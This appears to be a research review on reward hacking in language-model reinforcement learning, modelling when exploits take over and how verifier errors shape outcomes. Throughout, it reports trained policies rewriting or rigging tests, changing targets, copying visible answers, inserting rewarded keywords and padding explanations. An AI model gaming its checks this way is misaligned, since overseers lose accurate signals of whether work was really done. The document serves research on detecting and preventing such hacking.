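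Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate, however, stayed near zero throughout, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether the training data had contained too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of exactly 2,000 responses in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and trained three smaller models on them. All three models began hacking earlier when the share of hacks was higher. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time at every share, even at 5%, which is only 100 hacks, although it had hacked far less after training on the larger set, which contained nearly twice as many. The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number, although the two sets also differ in size. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final hacking rate, which was about 19% at a 5% share and around half at the higher shares.

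The imitation data also determined which exploit the policy used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's responses, rigged the test file in nearly every hack. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, never touched the test file and instead changed the puzzle's target to match something it could compute. A fitted curve has no parameter for this difference between two policies trained in the same environment with the same reward.

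*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports the same tendency in separate experiments on Countdown-Code, where 10% of the demonstrations were hacks. When trained on the proxy reward alone, the policy quickly began to exploit it. A comparison run trained on the gold reward provided a benchmark for honest accuracy.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the habit spread to other tasks. They gave the trained policies HumanEval problems with a few tests visible, and another language model flagged solutions that merely reproduced the visible answers. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after reinforcement learning on the puzzle, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B. These percentages are approximate because the flagging model agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators. The policies had learned to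 rig tests or targets in the puzzle but copied answers on HumanEval, so a list of the exploits seen in training would not have included the later one.

### The argument against extrapolation

These cases suggest that a fitted curve is a poor guide to exploits. Extrapolating the curve assumes that the policy will do more of what it already does, and that the proxy will be wrong about it in the same way as before. An exploit breaks both assumptions. The car on the ramp and the rigged test are new behaviors, rather than worse attempts at merging or solving the puzzle. True reward then depends on how many responses use the exploit, which is almost impossible to predict from measurements of the honest policy.

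Pan and colleagues concluded from their results that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. In all but one of the four environments they tested, proxy and true reward remained strongly and positively correlated across an agent's attempts, even in the agents that failed. The exception was the highway task with average speed as the proxy. A developer who checked whether the proxy usually agreed with the true reward would often have found that it did.

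The claim that nothing gave warning holds fairly well for true reward, at least before onset, but there were other signs. In Wu and Tang's runs, a large share of responses tried to rewrite the tests at step one. Reading a sample of them would have shown that the policy had found the loophole, even though the attempts were failing and the reward curve looked harmless. In the other LeetCode environment, the starting rate was small but measurable at 0.09%. With 256 responses per step, that is about one attempt every four steps, or 18 or so by step 80. The delay before takeover must therefore mostly reflect the time the behaviour took to grow, rather than a long wait for the first attempt. The view that takeovers are ordinary growth from a rare beginning starts from this observation.

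Countdown-Code's results were mixed even for true reward. For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hacking began as true reward levelled off. Someone using the gradual model would treat that plateau as a warning, but would expect a slow decline to follow. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, true reward dropped as hacking began, and the policies lost correct solutions they had been producing. Khalifa and colleagues plotted hack rates as rolling averages, so the plots make it hard to judge how abruptly hacking took over.

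A network's internal activations have so far been better for detecting hacks than for predicting them. Wu and Tang took pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker was cutting corners, none of them about programming, and used the difference in the model's activations as a "shortcut" direction. Scores along this direction separated hacking responses from the others almost perfectly. During training, however, the average score rose together with the hack rate, so it is useful for catching hacks as they happen, but there is no evidence that it rises beforehand. Pan and colleagues had less success with simulated agents when they tried to flag problematic networks by comparing their actions with those of a small trusted network. On the highway task with average speed as the proxy, their three detectors ranked a problematic network above an acceptable one between 53% and 71% of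 the time, where guessing gives 50%.

The starting rate isn't enough to predict when hacking takes off, either. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs on LeetCode problems with two kinds of loophole, including overwritten tests, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Some policies that hacked more before training took longer to reach a hack rate of one half. For the same initial policy, changing the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of responses per prompt could shift onset a lot. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse. Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe, and when Deng and colleagues used five runs to estimate the median onset of five others, they were off by 24% on average. The steady onset at 80 to 100 steps in the LeetCode experiment should therefore be read as a property of that recipe. Forecasting onset requires accounting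 for the rest of the recipe as well as the starting rate.

### Planted loopholes and short runs

The loopholes in these experiments were easy to find, and the researchers had put most of them there. In the LeetCode environments, a single response could rewrite the tests. Countdown-Code makes the loophole even easier to find, because its prompt tells the policy that only a passing test earns reward and asks it to return edited versions of both the solution and test files. A policy following these instructions needs to do little more to change the tests. Wu and Tang say that write access to the tests is not typical of real coding systems, and that restricting permissions is simpler than the remedy they propose. Khalifa and colleagues defend their design by citing other researchers who have documented the same kind of access in production training.

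Some training environments contain exploitable holes that nobody planted. Developers often build training tasks for coding agents from real repairs to public software. They restore the project to its state before a repair, ask the agent to fix the problem, and reward it if hidden tests pass. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) points out that careless preparation can leave the project's later history in the environment, where the agent can look up the repair. *Maco-RL* (2026), an account of training coding agents, reports that its agents recovered fixes from the project's history or copied the target code from other places where it survived, in both training and evaluation. The developers then removed the leftover material and protected the test files, so cases like this can't show how quickly such an exploit spreads.

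*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes a less conspicuous kind of natural error, in which test suites consistently accept certain incorrect programs. Each error is specific to one problem, so a policy that learns to produce one wrong program gains nothing on the next, whereas rewriting the tests works on every problem. The takeovers in the planted experiments were probably fast in large part because one trick earned reward on every prompt.

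The experiments with planted loopholes also left little room for gradual decline. Apart from the loophole, their verifiers were nearly exact. The LeetCode environments ran the full set of tests, and Countdown-Code checked the arithmetic. A policy that didn't use the loophole had no small errors to drift toward, so these runs could only fail suddenly or not at all. Their suddenness therefore isn't evidence about proxies that are slightly wrong in many places.

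These experiments also provide little evidence about long runs, because they were short. The LeetCode runs lasted 200 steps, and Countdown-Code's settings imply at most about 625. The policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many of the problems were too hard for them, which favours exploits. Six of the eight models trained directly on Countdown-Code never adopted the loophole, but a few hundred steps can't show whether they would have done so later. The exploits that did take over were ones a small model could find by chance almost immediately. An exploit that needs several correct moves in a row might first appear after thousands of steps, in a run that had looked healthy until then, and only runs of that length could show it.

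## A third view: steady growth from a rare starting behaviour

On this third view, a sudden takeover by an exploit is ordinary reinforcement of something the policy already did occasionally. Before training, 0.09% of responses in the LeetCode environment tried to replace the tests, and this exploit overtook honest solutions after 80 to 100 steps. The takeover looked abrupt, but steady learning could have produced it. If every update multiplies the odds of hacking by the same modest factor, the hack rate stays too small to notice for much of the run and then rises quickly.

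### Constant growth in the log-odds

The odds of hacking are h/(1 − h). Their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is zero when half of the responses hack. Suppose each training step adds 0.1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. With h₀ = 0.01%, the log-odds start at −9.21. The hack rate reaches 1% (log-odds of −4.60) near step 46 and 50% near step 92. It rises from 10% to 90% in about 44 steps, from step 70 to step 114.

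This S-shaped path is the logistic curve, which also describes a simple epidemic. For the first half of the wait, h is below 1%, so a developer who reads 50 responses will probably see no hacks. A smaller h₀ delays the curve without changing its shape. Starting at 0.001% would delay every milestone by 23 steps, but the rise from 10% to 90% would still take 44 steps.

Reinforcement learning with the natural gradient produces this curve. The natural gradient adjusts each update for how strongly a change in the parameters changes the policy's probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects it to the replicator equation, which evolutionary theorists use to model how a successful type spreads through a population. Under this equation, when the exploit earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the exploit's log-odds grow at a constant rate, however rare it is.

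### The plain policy gradient

Ordinary policy-gradient training starts more slowly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes it as a "warped" version of the replicator equation, and the case of two behaviours shows how.

Suppose the policy can either use the exploit, which earns 1, or do something else, which earns 0. It has a number for each behaviour, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the two logits into a probability h for the exploit and 1 − h for the alternative, so the average reward is h. The derivative of the average reward is h(1 − h) with respect to the exploit's logit and −h(1 − h) with respect to the other. Gradient ascent therefore increases the difference between the logits, which is the log-odds of the exploit, at a rate of 2h(1 − h).

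While the exploit is rare, this rate is about 2h, so a rarer exploit also grows more slowly. Equivalently, 1/h falls by about 2 per unit of time, with time measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Since 1/h starts at 1/h₀, takeoff comes after about 1/(2h₀) units, which is about 5,000 for h₀ = 0.01%.

| Hack rate | Constant growth of 0.1 per step (steps) | Plain policy gradient (time units) |
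|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 23 | 4,502 |
| 1% | 46 | 4,955 |
| 10% | 70 | 5,002 |
| 50% | 92 | 5,009 |
| 90% | 114 | 5,015 |

The units differ, so only the shapes are comparable. Neither equation contains a threshold or a switch, but if both curves are scaled to reach 50% at step 92, the plain gradient goes from 1% to 50% in one step, while constant growth takes 46 steps.

Growth starts slowly because the policy rarely samples the exploit. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) explains that the update to a sampled action's own logit is proportional to one minus the action's probability. For the same reward, an action with probability 0.1 gets nine times the update of one with probability 0.9. A rare exploit therefore gets nearly the full update each time it appears, but it appears in only a fraction h of responses.

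GRPO changes the speed of growth more than its shape. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push on a lone exploit about four times larger in a group of 16 and about eight times larger in a group of 64. As long as most groups contain at most one exploit, growth is still proportional to h, so takeoff comes sooner but its timing still depends on 1/h₀. This may partly explain why Deng and colleagues saw earlier onset with more responses per prompt, though they attribute it to finding the exploit sooner. Adam, which most of these experiments use, also rescales updates by the size of recent gradients, which can weaken the dependence on h.

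Under either equation, differences in h₀ that would go unmeasured can greatly change how long the exploit takes to spread. Starting rates of one in a million and one in a thousand both usually look like zero in a sample of 200 responses. With constant growth at 0.1 per step, the rate reaches 50% after 138 steps from the lower start and 69 from the higher one. Under the plain gradient, it takes about 500,000 units from the lower start and 500 from the higher one. A hidden difference in starting rates may explain why several of the models that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned on rigged examples looked almost free of the exploit and still took it up so quickly.

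### Discovery and amplification

Both equations average over every response the policy could write, but a real training step uses a finite sample, so training can't amplify the exploit until the policy has sampled it.

Suppose h₀ is one in a million and each step samples 1,000 responses. Each step then has about a 0.1% chance of finding the exploit, and the chance of having found it by step n is 1 − e^(−n/1000), which passes one half at step 693. One run in ten finds the exploit by step 105, and one in ten still hasn't found it by step 2,300. If the log-odds of hacking then grew by 0.1 per step, the hack rate would reach 50% about 138 steps after the exploit was found. Amplification would look the same in every run, but the step at which the hack rate reached 50% would depend mostly on chance.

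A single find may not be enough to start the takeover. If the first find takes 1,000 steps on average and each find doubles the exploit's rate, the second takes another 500, the third another 250, and so on, for a total of about 2,000. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the first few finds, which is the plain gradient's slow start at the level of individual samples. If the first find instead made the exploit a hundred times more likely, the second would follow about ten steps later.

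The LeetCode exploit, by contrast, was common enough to appear within the first few steps, which helps explain why the runs without countermeasures all switched to it within about 20 steps of one another.

An exploit within a policy's reach can also stay rare. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own vulnerable verifier. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using many variations of reinforcement learning. Reward hacking grew very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked the model to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the vulnerable and secure verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as reward. Some of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that passed weak tests, rather than from deliberate exploitation.

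The first exploits may not look deliberate either. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits and measured how often it used other kinds. The rate rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last one measured. At step 15, 62.5% of the 56 successful exploits came with no reasoning about cheating, compared with 17% of 192 at step 44. The experiment can't show how reinforcement learning would amplify exploits, because it used supervised training, where the model learns them from the data and doesn't have to find them. But it suggests that an estimate of h₀ based on signs of intent would be too low.

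### Planted keywords in a small model

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) is the most direct test of how h₀ affects timing. The post is from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts model training, and it also launches a programme of free credits for people who run similar experiments. The researchers planted an arbitrary exploit, a bonus for using a particular word that the prompt never mentioned, and trained Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta, for 100 steps with 128 responses per step.

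In the first test, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps to 50% | Average gain in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
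| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

The results fall between the predictions of the two equations. Under constant growth, the last column would be the same for every word. It is the same for the two more common words that started below 50%, but the rarer ones grew more slowly. Under the plain gradient, "copper" should have taken about 20 times as long as "forgotten", but it took only four times as long.

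The lowest frequencies in the table are uncertain. Every frequency is a multiple of 1/640, so the researchers probably measured them on 640 responses. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, and its true starting rate could be several times higher or lower. Words also differ in how easily they fit a story. Rewarding "copper" barely changed the rest of the text, but rewarding "Tuesday" shifted the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points, because the model started writing a different kind of story.

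Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rarity only slows its growth. The test didn't include rare enough behaviours to establish this. At 0.16%, "Tuesday" would turn up about once every five steps, so discovery didn't take long in any of these runs. An exploit with a starting rate of one in a million could go undiscovered for a whole 100-step run.

The second set of tests kept the exploit the same and varied the legitimate task. The model had to write a short text on a topic such as exercise that met explicit requirements, like having no commas and exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of the score for those requirements and a bonus for the word "silver".

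| Legitimate task | Legitimate score during training | Steps until half the responses said "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the legitimate task was impossible or already solved. In both cases every response gets nearly the same legitimate score, so the hidden bonus accounts for most of the reward differences within a group. The bonus accounts for a smaller share when responses still vary in how well they do the task. This matches Wu and Tang's result on LeetCode, where the exploit took over sooner when honest solutions earned less.

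Attempts to block the exploit sometimes backfired. Prime Intellect's researchers added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, and the model hacked more. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the rule also lowered the score the model could reach without hacking. When the 1-billion-parameter model was told not to write about metals, takeoff came at step 41 instead of step 64. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, which would raise h₀. They report one figure for each setting and no spread across random seeds, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

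They also tracked how much the hidden bonus varied within each group of responses. The variance stayed near zero while "silver" was rare, climbed as the word spread from near zero to half of the responses in about 20 steps, and peaked within two steps of takeoff, which they define as the point where the word passes 50% and stays there. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is h(1 − h), which is largest at 50%, so the peak has to fall near takeoff. The peak marks when the training signal is strongest, but it gives no early warning.

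### Competition with honest answers

A response could earn the bonus for "silver" and still meet the other requirements. But a response that rewrites the tests instead of solving the problem replaces an honest solution, and both earn full marks. The simple growth equations leave out this competition between test rewriting and honest solutions.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the known result that constant growth can't favour one of two equally rewarded answers, because both grow by the same factor and the ratio between them doesn't change. Suppose 20% of responses to a prompt are correct, 0.01% are hacks and the rest fail. Once training has removed the failures, hacks make up only 0.05% of what is left. On a prompt that the policy never solves, the same hack eventually makes up all the responses. The plain gradient is even worse for a rare hack, because it widens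 the lead of whichever rewarded answer is already more common.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out the general condition for hacks to gain on correct answers. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the fraction of responses it accepts and w the hacked share, the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. The hack rate is then h = p × w. For each of the three groups, correct (G), hacked (H) and rejected (N), let v be the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the log-probability of that group fastest. The hacked share grows if and only if

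(v_H − v_G) · (v_G − v_N) + w × |v_H − v_G|² > 0.

The first term is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For example, training on working programs might teach the policy to write more test code, which might help it more with rigging tests than with solving problems. The second term, hack bias, arises because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. It is never negative, and it grows with w as long as the directions stay the same, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

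When hacks are very rare, w and the second term are both close to zero, so hacks grow relative to honest answers only if leakage is positive. In the simplest policy, with one logit per group, leakage is −1 and the squared length is 2. The condition then becomes 2w > 1, so hacks gain only once they outnumber correct answers. In a neural network, where the groups share parameters, leakage can have either sign.

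A growing hacked share doesn't immediately lower true reward. If the verifier accepts 50% of responses and 20% of those are hacks, 40% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% and the hacked share to 40%, the proportion of correct responses rises to 48%. If the hacked share rises to 60% instead, with acceptance still at 80%, only 32% are correct. Moya and colleagues show that true reward falls exactly when the loss from the rising hacked share outweighs the gain from rising acceptance.

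They tested this in a contextual bandit, a simplified setting with one choice and one reward per prompt. True reward rose throughout when the hacked share started at 10%, fell throughout when it started at 50%, and rose and then fell when it started at 30%. The 30% curve has the same general shape as gradual decline, although the set of hacks was fixed from the start.

They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, to replace digits according to rules while the verifier checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on examples of which 30% were hacks, so the experiment supports their account of amplification but doesn't test a rare start. Because the directions change as the policy learns, meeting the condition at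 one step doesn't guarantee growth at the next. The derivation also assumes exact gradients, which real training only approximates.

### Learning shared across prompts

Because all prompts share the same parameters, what the policy learns on one changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this with a very small network of about 100,000 parameters, trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There are only 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer at every step. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem. In the main experiment, the researchers kept the verifier's error rate fixed and varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

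The main effect follows from how advantages work. Let V be the policy's average pass rate, and let u be the fraction of prompts that accept a particular wrong answer. On those prompts the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V. On the others it has −V. If the policy gives that answer equally often everywhere and the prompts influence one another equally, the average push is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

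Training makes the wrong answer more likely if the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts it, u, is larger than the policy's pass rate, V, and less likely otherwise. The same answer can become more common early in training and less common later, because V rises as the policy improves. If the policy already gives the answer mostly on prompts where the verifier accepts it, those prompts count for more and the effective u is higher. The number of different errors the verifier makes doesn't appear in the formula.

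The experiments showed both effects. Before reinforcement learning, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, every run with this universal error amplified it, and the hacked share rose by 60 percentage points on average. With GRPO, the share rose by 66 points when the error was universal and fell by 10 when each error worked on only one problem.

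To check that sharing was the cause, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, starting from the same parameters. The result no longer depended on how many problems accepted the error. In the shared network, the direction of change varied with the learning rate, and at the two highest rates training amplified even the errors that worked on a single problem.

These results matter for repairing a verifier. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the wrong answer that every problem accepted left the policy more accurate than removing errors specific to single problems, by 8 percentage points at the lower learning rate and 38 points at the higher one. The proxy reward was at least 0.97 either way, so it would not have shown the difference. A penalty on KL divergence did not substitute for repair. When errors were specific to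 single problems, a strong penalty preserved the original hacked share and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it also stopped training from suppressing the errors.

Rewriting the tests has u = 1, which is above the pass rate until the policy passes every test. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in u may explain why some studies find that reinforcement learning amplifies hacks and others don't, but they haven't measured u in those studies. Their network could only answer with two digits, and they planted the wrong answers before reinforcement learning began.

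Experiments with larger models give some indirect support. Deng and colleagues trained policies on LeetCode problems whose prompts showed some of the tests. At first, flawed programs that passed only those tests were fairly common, and programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer. Hard-coding nevertheless took over. It uses the same trick on every problem, whereas the flaws vary from program to program. The combined starting rate of all hacks would have been a poor predictor of the takeover.

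EleutherAI's difficulty with Qwen 3 may have a related cause. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models don't easily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of 13 new kinds when the prompt asked for hacks. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used them about 25% of the time, and Qwen under 5%. If that difference carries over to reinforcement learning, hacking could take over quickly in one model and barely spread in another, even with the same loopholes and the same starting rate.

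## How the kind of scoring error decides between delay, plateau and collapse

So far, smooth curves have come mostly from learned reward models, and sudden takeovers mostly from programs that check code or arithmetic. But a program can be wrong by small amounts, for example by accepting answers that are nearly right, and a language-model judge can have a single large blind spot. Experiments on such cases suggest that the shape of a run depends more on the scoring error and the policy being trained than on the kind of scorer.

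### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Such sums are easy to check exactly, so the researchers knew the true reward of every response. They introduced one error at a time into the verifier that supplied the training reward, and trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. With an exact verifier, the share of correct responses rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9.

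They sort the other runs into three groups. In a delay, true reward lags behind the exact-verifier run but ends up near the same level. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off well below the exact-verifier run. In a collapse, it eventually falls, often almost to zero. The table shows the percentage of 500 new problems that each trained policy answered correctly. Before training, Qwen answered 20.6% correctly and OLMo 16.2%.

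| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
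| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

With half its correct answers rejected, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the exact-verifier run, so calling this a "delay" is generous. It might have caught up with more steps, but a 500-step run is too short to tell.

False rejections did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

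Accepting near-misses did more damage. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer, so nearly all responses in a group got the same score and their advantages vanished. Training stalled while the policy was still making small mistakes. The policy didn't collapse, because getting close to the right answer takes most of the same arithmetic as getting it exactly.

This run fits neither the gradual nor the sudden model, because true reward stopped rising but didn't fall. The plateau may not be permanent, though. With a different variant of GRPO, true reward under the near-miss error held steady until around step 200, then began to fall as the policy produced more answers that were close but wrong.

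### Why "Certainly" and "python" ended differently

Either keyword earned full marks on every problem, and the policy could in principle have added it to an otherwise normal solution. It roughly did this with "Certainly", opening with the word and then working through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output that was usually wrong because the policy could not run the code. Reinforcing a word also reinforces the kind of response in which the policy already tends to use it.

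Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage using the exact verifier, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. Suppose one response in a group of four is correct. Its advantage is +1.73, and each wrong response gets −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is about +0.58 if it appears in the correct response and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong ones. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average before the trigger itself is rewarded.

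To test whether this predicts the outcome, they sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained OLMo model and listed three-word phrases with a frequency between 5% and 15%. They then trained one policy per phrase, using the phrase as the trigger, for all 30 phrases with positive conditional advantage and a random quarter of the 119 with negative conditional advantage. Rewarding "to the result" (frequency 12.1%, conditional advantage +0.27) led to a plateau at a true reward of 0.68. Rewarding "reason step by" (12.8%, −0.13) led to a true reward of 0.02, because the policy began repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage (−0.14) but was less common (5.9%). The policy stopped using the phrase and reached 0.89, about as good as with an exact verifier. "Add the first" was also uncommon (5.1%) but had a positive conditional advantage (+0.21).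 It spread along with correct solutions, and true reward levelled off at 0.72.

It is a little surprising that "let me verify" faded, since a response with the phrase always passes and so never gets a negative advantage. It probably faded because honest solutions seldom contained it and their share grew faster. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the leakage from correct answers to this hack would be negative. With the most frequent harmful phrases, training collapsed before honest solutions could overtake the hack.

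The result covers only phrases that were fairly common to begin with. Even the "rare" ones appeared in about one response in twenty, roughly fifty times as often as the test rewriting in the LeetCode environment, so the model was sure to find them. The runs also lasted at most 300 steps.

### Why the initial error rate was a poor guide

A verifier that rejected nearly every correct answer only delayed learning, while one that accepted a word the policy seldom used ruined it. In a cleaner comparison, Egashira and colleagues removed half of the near-miss verifier's accepted range, so that it accepted only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, yet true reward ended up lower, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range trains the policy to aim too high or too low, whereas a range on both sides of the correct answer favours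 neither direction.

The same verifier can also have different effects on different policies. The "python" loophole had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, because the model never wrote "python" during training. The near-miss verifier, which had only caused a plateau in the other models, made this one collapse at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%. The researchers suspect that this model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding closeness taught it nothing useful.

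The outcome also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned a false pass only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen got worse at first but started to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word. This fits Li and colleagues' condition, under which an exploit that works half the time no longer gives an advantage once the policy passes more than half the time.

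### Auditing a verifier before training

If the error rate is a poor predictor, another measurement might do better. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for one in a task where a program can score both a decision and the reasons for it. In the task, sets of rules allow or block a requested action, such as an intern's attempt to email private data to an outside address. The policy sees the rules, the request and the decision, and writes a short explanation. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features of a request were enough to determine the decision. True reward is high when the explanation cites those features and few others.

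The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, for 150 steps against verifiers that were each wrong in a different way. Its true reward on rules it had not seen started at 0.731. Training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The flawed verifiers produced four patterns:

- **Hacked.** One verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing everything always passes this check, so the policy padded its explanations. In one run, the proxy reached 0.940 while true reward fell to 0.667.
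- **Starved.** A verifier that checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision soon accepted everything. In 137 of the 150 steps, all responses in the group scored the same, so the policy learned nothing from them, and true reward ended at 0.714.
- **Diluted.** A verifier that misread each of the ten possible features 15% of the time gave a true reward of 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another.
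- **Harmless.** A verifier with one rule missing gave 0.875 and 0.840, about the same as the exact reward. It was often wrong about how good an explanation was, but usually right about which of two was better.

The padding is the most useful case for comparing the two models. The scorer was a program and the policy exploited one specific weakness, yet the decline was gradual. Unlike a rigged test, which either passes or fails, an explanation can be padded by degrees, and each extra feature could raise the score a little. The average number of cited features therefore rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The gap between proxy and true reward widened from the first steps.

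The diluted runs do not necessarily conflict with the arithmetic experiment, where much higher rates of random error only caused delay. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of explanations, and a run of 150 steps is too short to tell a delay from a lasting loss. With a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of updates, the same noise drove true reward down to 0.083, and one run trained on the exact reward fell to 0.401. Unstable training can therefore cause a collapse, and the verifier's errors can make it worse.

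The audit does not require a policy. The researchers wrote explanations of known quality, including padded, partial and irrelevant ones, for 60 requests and had each verifier score them. Selection error is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. The audit also records whether the verifier overrates or underrates explanations on average. A short trial run then measures the fraction of training steps that are useful, meaning that responses in a group receive different scores. That fraction times the selection error estimates how much bad ranking reaches the policy.

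Across 13 runs, the loss of true reward was roughly 1.81 times the product of the selection error and the fraction of useful steps for verifiers that overrated explanations, and 0.77 times that product for those that underrated them. For the padding run above, the selection error was 0.209 and the fraction of useful steps was 0.547, which predicts a loss of 0.21, close to the actual 0.204. For the starved run, the formula predicts 0.07, less than half the actual 0.158.

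These matches are less impressive than they look, because the researchers fitted the multipliers to the same runs, using an audit done after training. Their replication with different software, a second model and several training setups is a better test. The four patterns appeared again, and overrating was again worse than underrating, but the sizes of the effects differed. Training against the sufficiency check lowered true reward by 0.218 on average in the original experiments, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the ten replication runs. None of the explanations Arunkumar and colleagues tried, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for the difference. The second model, Phi-3.5-mini, was harmed more when it started out better at the task. Its loss of true reward rose from 0.017 to 0.087 after more preparatory training, presumably because the stronger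 version could better exploit the verifier.

An audit like this also depends on which test cases it includes. This one exposed the sufficiency check because the test set included padded explanations. It would not distinguish "Certainly" from "python" if the test cases were identical apart from the word, because the two words differ in what else the policy writes when it uses them. Conditional advantage captures that difference, but someone has to know the trigger to compute it.

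### Planted biases in a language-model judge

Language-model judges are learned, like reward models, but they often score against explicit lists of criteria, as a program might. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment for such judges. One judge scores each response against a rubric, and this score serves as the gold reward. A second judge checks for one habit, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the training reward when it detects that habit.

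The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, combining four habits with two sets of prompts: VerInstruct, which tests whether the model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations. In six settings, the model adopted the rewarded habit while gold reward fell or stalled. The other two, friendly phrases on VerInstruct and a fixed layout on HealthBench, showed no hacking. The experimenters suspect that the habits were too rare in those settings for the model to find in time.

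| Prompts | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio in first 60 steps | Onset (step) | Range of possible onsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
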